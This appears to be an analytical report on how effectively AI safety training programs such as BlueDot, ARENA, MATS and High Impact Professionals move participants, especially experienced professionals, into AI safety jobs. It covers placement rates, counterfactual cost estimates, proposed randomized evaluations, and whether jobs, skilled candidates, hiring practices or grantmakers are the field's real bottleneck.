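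About five months after the 2024 extension of its research fellowship, MATS found that 61 percent of the scholars were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 percent were doing some safety-related work. A third of the scholars were pursuing independent research, possibly living on grants. If the 61 percent includes all of these independent researchers, only 28 percent of the scholars had other full-time safety work. LASR Labs, a full-time research program in London, reports that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It doesn't give the number of alumni or a date, and its examples include people doing PhDs.

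Few of ARENA's participants were experienced professionals in the sense of having five years of work behind them. Ten of the 33 in the fourth round had more than four years' experience as software engineers. For later rounds, ARENA reports how many had more than one year, a much lower bar:

- five of 28 in the fifth round
- six of 27 in the sixth
- seven of 29 in the seventh
- four of 26 in the eighth.

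ARENA called many participants in the seventh round mid-career software engineers, although the vast majority of participants were in their mid-twenties to early thirties. In the eighth round, many were researchers leaving academia, from fields such as epidemiology and particle physics. They may have years of research experience but little or no engineering experience.

ARENA doesn't say whether the people with confirmed positions were experienced professionals. Eight participants in each of the fifth and eighth rounds were already doing AI safety work or a fellowship when they joined. They are the most likely to have arrived with offers, and a new position might not be a career change for them.

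### Comparing the figures

The table gives each group's size, which roles counted as AI safety jobs, and when the program checked whether participants had one. Each program produced the figures for its own participants.

| Group counted | Role counted | Reached it | When checked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 participants, rounds 1 to 4 | High-impact career, any cause | 38 (27%) | Spring 2025 | High Impact Professionals |
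| 359 people, described as having completed the program | High-impact career, any cause | 76 (21%) | February 2026 | High Impact Professionals |
| 359 participants, rounds 1 to 7 | High-impact career, any cause | 79 (22%) | May 2026 | High Impact Professionals |
| 569 participants, rounds 1 to 9 | High-impact career, any cause | 97 (17%) | August 2026 | High Impact Professionals |
| Graduates, number not given | "Impactful role", not defined | 25% | Within six months of the course | BlueDot Impact |
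| About 5,000 people trained | "High-impact job", not defined | About 1,000 (20%) | 2025, any time after the course | BlueDot Impact |
| About 330 participants in the 2022 course | Roughly full-time work on AI safety | 123 (37%), including any of the 18 already doing it | 2024 | BlueDot Impact |
| 33 participants, round 4 | Full-time AI safety position | 4 (12%) | Last day | ARENA |
| 28 participants, round 5 | Full-time AI safety position, including PhDs | 8 (29%), most held beforehand | Last day | ARENA |
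| 27 participants, round 6 | Full-time AI safety position | 4 (15%) | Last day | ARENA |
| 29 participants, round 7 | Full-time AI safety position | None reported | Last day | ARENA |
| 26 participants, round 8 | Full-time AI safety position | 6 (23%), all held beforehand | Last day | ARENA |
| 36 scholars in the 2024 extension | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% | About five months later | MATS |
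| Alumni, number not given | Work in AI safety or security | 90% | Not stated | LASR Labs |

Only some of these rows can be compared. ARENA asked much the same question at the same point in each round, so its rows are comparable if readers exclude the offers participants already had. HIP's rows cover one program as it grew, but participants had different amounts of time to change jobs.

MATS and BlueDot's 2022 course used the most similar measures of the programs here: both counted people working full-time on AI safety some time after the program. But MATS checked after about five months and BlueDot after one to two years. MATS participants also already had research training, while BlueDot's had taken a part-time course. BlueDot hasn't said what its 25 percent figure counts, so it can't be compared with the other figures.

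No row in the table gives the rate at which experienced professionals move into AI safety. HIP admits experienced people, but it counts moves into any cause. The other programs count AI safety jobs more directly, but they mix professionals with students and recent graduates. As a rough guide, a professional could start from HIP's rate of 22 to 27 percent among people who had had about six months or more to make a move, and expect a lower rate for AI safety alone.

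The organizations that might have the most relevant data have not published what share of their participants found AI safety jobs. Successif has described individual advisees' new jobs, but not the share of all advisees who found one. 80,000 Hours and Arkose haven't published this figure for the people they advised, nor have Coefficient Giving and BlueDot for recipients of their transition grants.

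A small study would be enough to find out how many participants reach AI safety jobs. Providence College traced 126 people without a survey reply from any of them. Successif's published advice draws on sessions with just over 200 people, and one person could look up that many public profiles in about a week.

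## How much of the change the programs caused, and at what cost

A program's effect is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. Evaluators can't observe the second, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it.

Suppose a security engineer at a bank takes a course in early 2025 and a year later joins a team that protects model weights. If she would otherwise have stayed at the bank for good, the course caused the move. If she would have joined the same team on her own in 2027, the course gained the field one year of her work. If she would have moved in 2026 anyway, but to a job that made little use of her skills, the course's effect is the difference in value between the two jobs.

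If a professional stays in AI safety for ten years, a program that caused the move is worth about ten times as much as one that only brought it forward by a year. Both count as one success in a tally of placements, which also includes people on whom the program had no effect. The effect can also be negative, for example when someone spends six months on courses but could have got a job by applying right away.

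### Why motivated applicants make any program look good

If a course does nothing for the 100 people it admits, but 30 of them would have found AI safety jobs within two years anyway, the organizers can truthfully report that 30 percent of participants moved into the field. If they admit only the most motivated applicants next time, the rate might rise to 40 percent, and the course would seem to have improved.

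Comparing participants before and after a course doesn't show how much of the change the course caused. A course for newcomers admits few people who already work in the field, so the number working in it has little room to fall.

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programs, including BlueDot Impact, ARENA, SPAR and MATS. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and those that discussed what participants would have done without the program relied on participants' own accounts. In a MATS survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people, not how much it helps them. This concern is fair, although people willing to work unpaid still need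 to find a mentor and a job.

Participants' own accounts are still some evidence of a program's effect. A participant can report that she had never heard of AI safety before a course, but she can't know whether a friend or a news story would have led her to it six months later.

### BlueDot's study of its 2022 course

BlueDot Impact has published the most detailed estimate of the effects of a part-time course in this field. In 2022 it received 450 applications for its AI alignment course and offered places to 342 people. Two years later, it tried to find out how many of the 342 worked on AI safety and how many would have done so without the course.

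The application form asked for a resume or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. BlueDot used these answers to estimate that 18 of the 342 people (5 percent) already worked on AI safety when it accepted them. To find out what people were doing in 2024, staff searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January of that year. They counted 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105. BlueDot reports the 123 as 37 percent of the 342, but it is 36 percent.

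BlueDot then divided the 105 according to their applications. Twenty had shown no interest in an AI safety career and either planned a different one or had no plans. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 went on to do, read their survey answers, and concluded that most would not be working in AI safety without the course. Its closing summary, however, credits the course with all 20. The other 85 had wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot says the course helped them find suitable roles sooner and do more in them, but doesn't estimate how much sooner.

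Using the applications was a good idea, because people wrote down their plans before the course could influence them. But plans are an imperfect guide to what people would have done without the course. All 20 had some interest in AI alignment, since they applied to a course on it, and a few might have entered the field anyway as it grew. But some of the 85 might have failed to get a job or given up without the course. The course could therefore have caused fewer than 20 moves, or well over 20.

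### What each move cost

BlueDot put the cost at roughly £440 a student. For 342 students, that is about £150,000. The cost per move depends on how many moves the course caused:

| Assumption | Moves caused | Cost per move |
|---|---|---|
| The course caused every move | 105 | £1,400 |
| It caused the moves of all 20 people with no earlier interest, and no others | 20 | £7,500 |
| Half of those 20 would have moved anyway | 10 | £15,000 |
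| Half of those 20 would have moved anyway, but so would only four in five of the other 85 | 27 | £5,600 |

The £1,400 figure is too low, because it would be right only if none of the 85 people already planning to enter the field would have done so on their own. Any of the other figures could be right.

The table leaves out moves that the course only brought forward, and these could matter as much. If the 85 started three months sooner on average, the field gained about 21 years of work. If this were the course's only benefit, each extra year would have cost about £7,100, excluding salary. If they started only a week sooner, each extra year would have cost about £92,000. BlueDot could narrow this range by asking alumni when, before taking the course, they had expected to find a job.

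Participants' time is the largest omission from these sums. If each of the 342 spent 40 hours on the course, and an hour of their time was worth £25, they contributed £342,000, more than twice what BlueDot spent. If the course caused 20 moves, including this time would raise the cost per move from £7,500 to about £24,600. Many participants presumably enjoyed the reading and discussions, so counting every hour overstates the cost, but a busy professional with children would have had other uses for those evenings.

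The sum also leaves out whatever other programs spent on the same people. Someone might have taken the course in 2022, won a research fellowship and then lived on a grant before finding a job. If BlueDot, the fellowship and the funder each count that person as a success, adding their totals together counts one new worker three times.

Even so, the course was probably good value. Most AI safety funders would consider its cost justified if it caused ten moves or saved each of the 85 a few months. A transition grant needs a much larger effect per person to justify its cost. BlueDot's average grant is about $63,000, so if half of the recipients found AI safety jobs and half of those would have found them anyway, each move the grants caused would cost about $252,000.

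It is unclear whether a course today would do as well. BlueDot Impact expects its current courses to achieve more because its materials are better, its facilitators are trained, and there are more jobs for graduates. In 2022 the logistics took one person three months of full-time work, and BlueDot has since automated most of them. But AI safety is much better known than in 2022, so more of today's participants would probably enter the field without a course.

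### The missing comparison group

BlueDot evaluated its own course. Its staff had to decide what counted as a sign of work motivated by AI safety and judge what 20 people would have done without the course. Staff who believe in a course tend to resolve unclear cases in its favor. BlueDot also didn't say how many alumni answered the survey.

The field was also growing fast. Estimates of its size more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, and there were clearly many more jobs by BlueDot's follow-up. Many people interested in AI alignment would have found work in those two years without taking any course.

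BlueDot had a rough comparison group for its 2022 course, because it did not offer places to 108 of the 450 applicants. It had asked them for the same information as everyone else, so staff could have looked them up online as they did the participants. Thomas-Walters reports that Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that organizers can never know which steps participants took because of it. That is too pessimistic, given this comparison group.

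Excluding the 18 people who were already in the field, 105 of the 324 people with places (32 percent) had moved into AI safety by 2024. If 22 of the 108 unsuccessful applicants (20 percent) had also moved, the difference of 12 percentage points would amount to about 39 extra moves, at roughly £3,900 each. If 32 had moved, the difference would be less than 3 points, or about nine extra moves at £16,700 each.

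This comparison would overstate the course's effect, because BlueDot presumably gave places to the stronger applicants. A small difference would therefore suggest that the course had little effect, while a large one could reflect either good teaching or good selection. Because the smaller group has only 108 people, the 12-point difference in the first example would be compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 3 to 21 points. A more recent course would make a better test, because BlueDot now rejects far more applicants, many of whom must be close to the standard for admission.

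### How High Impact Professionals values a career change

High Impact Professionals (HIP) puts a dollar value on each career change. For everyone in its Impact Accelerator Program, and everyone it knows an employer hired through its Talent Directory, it does the following:

1. It estimates how much good the new role does in a year.
2. It reduces that amount for what it calls the individual counterfactual.
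3. It reduces it again for the program counterfactual.
4. It adds up the result over two and a half years, or over the length of the contract if that is shorter, and counts nothing after that.

HIP names an individual counterfactual and a program counterfactual in its outline of the method but does not define them. The first probably concerns what would have happened if someone else had taken the role, and the second probably concerns the chance that the person would have moved without HIP.

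In an invented example, a finance manager becomes head of operations at a nonprofit, a role HIP values at $100,000 a year. The runner-up would have done 70 percent as much good, so the manager adds $30,000 a year. She had a 60 percent chance of making the same move without the program, so HIP can claim only 40 percent of that, or $12,000 a year. Over two and a half years, the total is $30,000.

The estimate is very sensitive to the two adjustments because they are multiplied together. If the runner-up would have been 90 percent as good, and the manager had an 80 percent chance of moving anyway, High Impact Professionals (HIP) could claim only $5,000. A careful evaluator could defend either set of numbers. HIP's director, Nina Friedrich, says the top candidate is often significantly stronger than the next, which favors the higher estimate. Employers could check this by rating their runners-up.

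The two-and-a-half-year limit is cautious for someone who stays in the field for 15 years, but too high for someone who would have made the same move a year later, because the program then added only one year of work. HIP would have to allow for this in the program adjustment.

### The 16.2 multiplier

High Impact Professionals (HIP) estimated that it had $2.5 million in counterfactual impact in 2025, with a multiplier of 16.2, or about $16 worth of good for every dollar it spent. Dividing the impact by the multiplier gives about $154,000, which is presumably what HIP spent. That is between the minimum ($136,000) and preferred ($191,000) budgets it had proposed for the year. Most of the $2.5 million is the estimated value of people's work, not money that anyone received.

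Part of the total comes from giving pledges. HIP recorded about 70 new pledges in 2025, including 18 lifetime pledges of 10 percent. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, from Giving What We Can, gives a guidance figure of $10,000 per lifetime 10 percent pledge, so the 18 would be worth $180,000. Using Giving What We Can's assumptions, HIP also projects that its pledges will move more money to charities than HIP's annual running costs.

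If the other 50 or so pledges raised the value of giving to $250,000, the remaining $2.25 million would have come mostly from the 50 or more career changes. That is at most $45,000 each, or $18,000 a year for two and a half years. This is modest for senior people in roles that HIP considers high-impact, which suggests that HIP's adjustments are substantial. HIP's 2024 claims of over $1.8 million and 36 career changes imply a similar value per career change.

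The multiplier falls to about 9 if HIP has overestimated the value of its career changes by a factor of two, and is about 3 even if HIP has overestimated it by a factor of ten.

HIP's costs are low partly because volunteers and participants bear some of them. If 200 participants each spent 24 hours on the program, and their time was worth $50 an hour, they contributed $240,000 worth of time, more than HIP spent. Adding that to the cost would reduce the multiplier to about 6.

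HIP's figure is also an average of past results, so it is weak evidence of what additional money would achieve. Giving What We Can gives the same warning about its own multiplier. A very small team that relies on volunteers may get more from each dollar than a larger one, and HIP has hired two directors to expand its capacity from 2026.

The 16.2 figure is hard to use for a donor who cares mainly about AI safety because it combines career changes in every cause. To combine them, HIP had to decide how a year at a malaria charity compares with a year in AI policy, and people who agree on every fact about a participant could still disagree about that by a factor of 100. The cost per career change is easier to interpret. HIP spent about $3,100 for each change it reported, including any that would have happened anyway, and an unknown share of those changes were in AI safety.

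### What trials of job retraining have found

For decades, governments have paid to retrain unemployed workers, and economists have tested these programs much more rigorously than anyone has tested a course in AI safety. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) reviewed 207 evaluations of training, job-search help and subsidized employment, and included only studies that had a comparison group or corrected statistically for differences between people who took part and people who didn't.

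The average effect on employment was small at first but grew. Within a year of finishing, programs typically raised the share of participants in work by 1 to 3 percentage points, compared with similar people who didn't take part. The gain was 3 to 5 points after one to two years and 5 to 12 points after more than two. Help with job searches had much the same effect early and late, while the benefits of training took longer to appear. AI safety programs that check on participants after six months may therefore be measuring too early.

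These results make it hard to believe that BlueDot caused all 105 moves. That would be an effect of 32 percentage points, far beyond the usual range for any kind of program in the review. Twenty moves would be an effect of about 6 percentage points, near the top of the range expected after one to two years. The comparison is rough, because steering employed people toward a particular field may be easier than getting unemployed people into work.

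The closest parallel to career advising comes from a randomized trial of two federal programs for job seekers in the United States. Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mathematica, a research firm, and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 people at over 200 job centers to one of three groups. The first got only basic services, the second also got individual help from staff, and the third could get funded training as well. Individual help raised people's earnings over the 30-month follow-up. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) caution that the results might have been different in a stronger economy.

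The trial was less informative about training. Even with 34,000 people, it didn't establish whether vocational training worked, as Wilson (2019) points out in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA*. Wilson was writing for an advocacy group that supports such training, but his point is a useful caution against reading the trial as proof that training failed.

The workers in these studies were very different from lawyers or engineers moving into AI safety. Most of the estimates that Card and colleagues collected were for people claiming unemployment benefits, who typically had to attend the programs to keep their benefits. The programs helped the long-term unemployed most and had smaller effects on older workers. Experienced professionals usually have jobs and join courses by choice. Many also take a pay cut to enter AI safety, so an evaluator who measured earnings would record some of the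 best outcomes as failures.

Card and colleagues found that randomized trials and other designs with comparison groups gave similar results on average, so a good study in AI safety probably doesn't have to be a randomized trial. They also note that the studies measured effects on participants, not on the people who might otherwise have got the same jobs. This gap would probably matter more in a field as small as AI safety.

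### A study that would settle the question

BlueDot Impact receives enough applications to run a randomized trial. Its staff could accept the clearly strong applicants and reject the clearly unsuitable ones as usual, then draw lots among those in between. Applicants would learn about the lottery on the form and agree to let researchers follow their careers. Someone who didn't know the results of the draw would later look up what everyone was doing.

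A lottery of this kind would lose little, because admissions staff are not good at ranking borderline applicants. BlueDot had rated a quarter of participants in the March 2024 alignment course "neutral" when they applied, including a fifth of those who turned out to be strong. Jones concluded that the ratings had some predictive power but were far from accurate, and that BlueDot had probably rejected good people.

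The researchers should record when each person started an AI safety job, to distinguish people who moved because of the course from those who would have moved anyway, but later. Suppose that after six months, 15 percent of the people who won places have such jobs, compared with 8 percent of those who didn't. If the figures after three years are 30 and 29 percent, the course mostly helped people move sooner. If they are 30 and 20 percent, it brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out. To find out whether the course also led to better jobs, the researchers could ask experienced hiring managers to rate each job without telling them which group the person was in.

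To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 20 to 30 percent, the trial would need about 290 people in each group. Detecting an increase from 20 to 25 percent would take about 1,100 in each. BlueDot could recruit the smaller sample within months and perhaps the larger one within a year or two. To measure the effect on experienced professionals in particular, it would need the same number of them and should hold a separate draw for them. The main practical difficulty is that people who lose the draw can read the materials online, apply again or join another course. BlueDot could ask them to wait, but the measured effect will shrink as more of them find a substitute.

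Thomas-Walters proposes a cheaper alternative that uses existing records. Many programs score applicants and admit those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably very similar, so if the share who later work in AI safety jumps at that point, the program probably caused the jump. If 15 percent of those who narrowly missed a place work in the field 18 months later, compared with 22 percent of those who narrowly got one, the estimated effect is 7 percentage points. Most of the information is on public profiles, but programs would still need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way. Most programs are also so small that they would have to pool their records.

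Another method is to match participants with similar people who never applied. Social Finance, a nonprofit, is doing this for American job training with large government datasets. The method would work less well here because those datasets don't include how worried people are about AI, and that worry is probably the main reason some people enter the field and others don't.

In the comments on the audit, a reader who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a good objection to studying borderline applicants. The reader thought that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and organizers would learn nothing about those three from a study at the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on whether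 outstanding people need a program to discover the field or only to move through it faster. A funder can use a cutoff study to decide whether to pay for more places, but can't use it to judge whether the program should exist.

Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to randomizing its admissions. MATS depends on volunteer mentors who want to choose the best candidates, and he thinks AGI may be only a few years away, so a weaker group of fellows would be a significant loss. He also noted that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are strong reasons for MATS not to hold a lottery, but they apply much less to a large online course, and not at all to a study of past applicants. BlueDot could start such a study now, since it has several years of applications and all of those applicants have had time to change jobs.

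## Whether candidates or jobs are in short supply

AI safety organizations say they need more people. Hundreds apply when they advertise a job, yet some jobs stay open for months. In the 2026 interview study of experienced professionals trying to enter the field, one organization reported 670 applications for a special-projects job. Someone deciding whether to retrain hears both that the field badly needs help and that employers reject almost everyone who applies.

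The value of retraining depends on what is scarce. If nobody available can do a job, training a suitable person gets work done that otherwise wouldn't happen. If 20 applicants could already do it well, training another mostly changes who gets it. If employers can't recognize good candidates, better hiring tests would help more than another course. And if the field lacks founders and grantmakers, who create jobs, programs should prepare more founders and fewer employees.

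### What the interviews found

The study included 25 new interviews, 18 with professionals making a serious effort to enter AI safety and 7 with organization leaders and people who work on recruiting or developing talent. The professionals had 15 years of experience on average, and some had more than 30. They came from technology, law, government, healthcare and other fields.

Many candidates described long hiring processes. One went through an eight-stage process that took eight months and included two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know about their earlier submission. The same person found application forms that were advertised as taking half an hour but contained several essay questions.

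These hours add up across applicants. In the paper's example, 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, which makes 2,000 hours of work, and only four of those hours lead to a job. Even if 90 percent of the applications were AI-generated and took no real effort, the other 50 people would have spent 200 hours, or five working weeks.

Most applicants learn little from a rejection. Seven interviewees called better feedback one of the field's biggest opportunities, because candidates often can't tell whether they lacked a skill, described it badly or applied at the wrong time. Someone who doesn't know why she was rejected may take another course she doesn't need.

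Three organizations struggled to judge credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were supposed to be about values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. A lawyer who had thought hard about AI risk on her own could do badly on these questions.

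Most of the professionals came forward because of the authors' first article, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, which drew on seven interviews and one written reply from organizations. It argued that managers and operations staff had no reliable way into the field, and invited readers to share their own attempts, successful or not. People who had struggled had more reason to respond. The authors were also paying for their own moves into AI safety, and acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a problem. The second study didn't separate people who had found jobs from those still looking. The interviews are good evidence that these hiring problems exist, but not of how common they are.

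### Too few posts

A simple explanation is that more suitable people want to work in AI safety than the field has jobs for. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyzes the AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. There were about 1,200 a year, across 540 organizations. The 53 nonprofits Zurek identified posted 440 of them, or about 147 a year combined.

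The number of openings varies widely by profession. The table shows how many postings listed each skill among the most important, and the yearly average. Many postings listed more than one skill.

| Skill | Postings in three years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 524 |
| Policy | 890 | 297 |
| Software engineering | 758 | 253 |
| Operations | 702 | 234 |
| Information security | 683 | 228 |
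| Management | 512 | 171 |
| Outreach | 253 | 84 |
| Legal | 44 | 15 |
| Finance | 43 | 14 |

The operations figure is too high because 80,000 Hours counted strategy jobs under it until mid-2024. Even so, an operations manager had many times more openings than a lawyer or an accountant. A lawyer seeking a legal job in AI safety would find little more than one posting a month, and most of those also called for policy skills. Zurek concluded that the field probably doesn't need to attract more people from law and finance.

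Postings are only a rough measure of jobs. Some are to replace someone who left, some appear more than once, and others cover several hires. Employers also fill many jobs without advertising, especially senior ones. Zurek found 349 postings for leadership roles, about 116 a year, and expects the board underrepresents such jobs. Only 8.6 percent of these postings listed research as a main skill, so experienced managers don't need to become researchers to qualify for most of them.

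Two counts of openings by seniority seem to conflict. In 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), jobs for people with one to nine years of experience were the most common, and fewer were for senior people. But AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found that 46 percent of 69 open roles at eight organizations had senior titles, such as director or chief of staff, and only 6 percent were open to people early in their careers. The two counts cover different employers and dates, but titles probably explain part of the difference. Only 11 of the 69 roles gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four. In a young field, a "head of" role may require only mid-career experience, so someone with 20 years of experience could find many senior-sounding jobs too junior.

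Some employers are growing quickly. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, said it had doubled in size in six months, planned to double again in the next six, and was hiring for ten roles. Others can't expand even when they have work and people to supervise it. MATS Research found that internal limits on headcount prevented some large organizations from hiring.

A shortage of jobs explains why so many people get rejected, but not why some jobs stay open for months. An employer with plenty of suitable applicants should be able to fill a job quickly.

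### Too few people with the needed skills

Most applicants may be unsuitable, so an employer could receive 670 applications and still have nobody to hire. Employers' accounts support this for some jobs. Leaders at AI safety organizations surveyed in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported particular trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field.

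The survey results are encouraging for experienced professionals who have one of these skills, but less so for those who expect a long career to set them apart. Respondents thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty for an AI policy role. Several also said that, for jobs other than technical research, someone talented or with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship.

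The shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others also limits junior hiring at technical employers. MATS Research found that organizations look for people who can work independently from the start, and reject promising candidates who would need help. Training more graduates for junior roles can't solve this problem, because each one hired would need supervision.

AI tools may be widening this gap. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers use coding agents much more effectively than junior engineers, because they notice bad designs that junior engineers accept. Organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. That favors an engineer with 15 years of experience, although the big AI companies mostly choose from their existing engineering staff to fill jobs building safety measures into their products.

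MATS's interviewees saw direct experience of government, combined with knowledge of policy, as the main gap in governance. Former civil servants have both, but some people in the field consider them too rigid, so the skill may be scarce partly because employers discount it.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence, Zurek notes that many management and operations posts also attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. She also reports that organizations hiring for senior operations jobs mostly find junior candidates who are committed to the mission or senior candidates who have little commitment to it. Outside hires are common in finance and legal roles, but program managers usually need to know the field well. A course can teach some of that knowledge, so retraining could plausibly fill this gap.

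But one leader interviewed for the first article said that operations hiring was not one of their organization's main challenges, because they had recently filled the vacancy through a referral.

At the organization where people with impressive operations résumés did badly in work trials, someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well by setting priorities, working thoroughly and showing independent judgment. This suggests that good applicants are rarer than résumés imply, but also that an employer relying on résumés might have rejected the best person.

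### Employers may be choosing badly

One hiring manager in the interview study routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed immediately qualified to advance. If a quarter of them could do the job, the employer would have at least five suitable people. If the vacancy still went unfilled, that would suggest a problem with selection, or standards higher than the job requires.

Employers disagree about what they want. Some people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* put commitment to the mission first, because they thought they could teach a new hire about the field. Others put professional skill first, and took willingness to accept the field's salaries as good evidence of commitment. The authors suspect that hiring managers sometimes mistake a lack of knowledge about AI safety for a lack of concern. If so, a short course could help an experienced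 applicant just by teaching her the vocabulary.

Some vacancies are also badly designed. Five interviewees in the later study described employers combining several unrelated tasks into one job. Four said job descriptions used terms that people from other industries wouldn't search for. Another employer tested candidates on a different skill from the one the job mainly required.

The employers' caution is understandable given the volume. Reading 670 applications at five minutes each takes 56 hours. At 30 seconds each, the lower estimate in the study, it takes less than six hours, but the reader will miss anything unusual. Applicants also use AI to tailor their résumés, and one recruiter spoke to people who couldn't discuss the experience listed on theirs. A recommendation from a trusted colleague avoids many of these problems. MATS Research found that employers valued such recommendations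 more than credentials, interviews or publications. Relying on recommendations helps employers choose safely, but applicants with no contacts in the field may never be seriously considered.

Some organizations would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Whether that is sensible depends on how much damage a bad hire would do. Suppose the damage would take 12 months of good work to repair. Searching for six more months is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a bad hire by more than 50 percentage points. If the damage would take five years of good work to repair, a reduction of just over 10 points would be enough. A long search can therefore make sense for an executive director, but it is much harder to justify for someone managing a small team.

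One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Applicants from any graduate field took a single national assessment of skills such as writing and analysis. Those who passed could work for any federal agency that wanted them, and had two paid years to find out whether the job suited them. AI safety has many separate employers, who would first have to agree on what to test. But a shared assessment, for example for operations jobs, could spare candidates from taking a similar test for every application.

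### Too few founders and grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's staff argue that the field has money and ideas but lacks people to turn them into organizations. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that donors spent a total of about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Zurek cites an estimate of only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

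lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, made the case in detail. The name is the username of Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance. He estimated that a new grantmaker there would move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At $200,000 per worker, $30 million would pay 150 people for a year. His argument depends on several premises:

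- Philanthropists have money that they want to spend on AI safety but can't yet spend well.
- More grantmakers would find or create good projects that existing ones would miss.
- Few candidates can do the job, so each person who turns it down usually leaves one fewer grantmaker.

The first premise looks sound. On the second, Coefficient Giving says that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support, such as policy work in neglected countries, tools for verifying treaties, and better reporting of AI incidents. Its staff therefore outline projects themselves, look for founders and persuade them to take the money, which takes much more time than assessing applications. Founders are scarce too, but lukeprog argues that grantmakers can find more if they have time to search.

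Scott Alexander, a blogger and occasional temporary grantmaker, objected that he could name five organizations that could each use another $10 million. Another fund hires people like him to investigate for a month or two and give away millions. If that works, it is unclear why Coefficient Giving can't give its money away sooner. lukeprog replied that some organizations want to diversify their funding, some wouldn't use the extra money well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standards, and others are waiting for staff to review them. The last reason supports hiring more grantmakers, but Coefficient Giving could also move money faster by lowering its standards or reviewing organizations less thoroughly.

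Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the worker estimate was too low and that the relevant number was how many people could work in AI safety if they had funding. That is a fair reply if grantmakers do bring in new people. Aaron Scher, another commenter, wanted evidence that searching for founders succeeds often enough to justify the time. Coefficient Giving says the searches have succeeded often enough, but it has not published how many organizations resulted or what became of them.

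Some evidence counts against the third premise. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied. In June, an anonymous commenter posted what they said was its rejection email for the same jobs, which mentioned over 1,500 applications. If the email is genuine, Coefficient Giving had many applicants but too few who met its standards. When asked why it didn't hire the runners-up, lukeprog said that many rounds ended with too few people above the bar, and that managers had little time to support weaker hires. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* adds that technical hires are scarce because most people who could do the job could also succeed as researchers and don't want to leave research.

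These arguments come partly from job advertisements, which can be expected to stress the importance of the jobs. Zurek looked for solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders and found none. She thought the field probably needed more founders, but that it might instead have enough potential founders and too little support for them.

If Coefficient Giving is right, programs that prepare employees are useful but depend on other people to create the jobs. A newly funded organization needs engineers, managers and an accountant, but training more people for those jobs won't create the organization. Programs could therefore ask experienced participants whether they would consider starting one, as High Impact Professionals does in its entrepreneurship track. Someone who has run a department of 40 people has hired staff and managed budgets, though she may need a co-founder who knows AI safety.

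Programs could also prepare people to make grants. lukeprog says that some grantmaking jobs suit recent graduates, but that Coefficient Giving can hire only so many of them before it needs experienced managers to supervise them. According to the rejection email, strong candidates knew the field, proposed good projects and reasoned well under uncertainty. A course could have participants investigate a real proposal and defend a funding decision. One commenter suggested giving promising people small budgets first, which would also produce evidence of their judgment.

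### How one success can displace another

A simple calculation shows how the number of jobs limits what programs can achieve. Zurek puts the number of people expected to finish technical research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, and part-time courses train thousands more. Assume that:

- 3,000 different people finish a program each year and want a job in AI safety
- employers hire 600 people a year from outside the field, including replacements for those who leave it.

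If graduates filled all of those jobs, 20 percent of graduates would move into AI safety. Better teaching could not raise the average above 20 percent unless employers created more posts. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Graduates wanting jobs | Jobs open to them | Highest transition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 600 | 20% |
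| A third of jobs go to people who took no program | 3,000 | 400 | 13% |
| Only half of the graduates want a job in the field | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| Employers create another 300 jobs | 3,000 | 900 | 30% |
| 50 graduates start organizations that each hire eight others | 3,000 | 1,050 | 35% |

The last row shows why founders matter so much. The 50 founders are less than 2 percent of the graduates, but they and their staff would fill 450 new jobs. This is optimistic because it depends on funders backing all 50 and on their organizations surviving.

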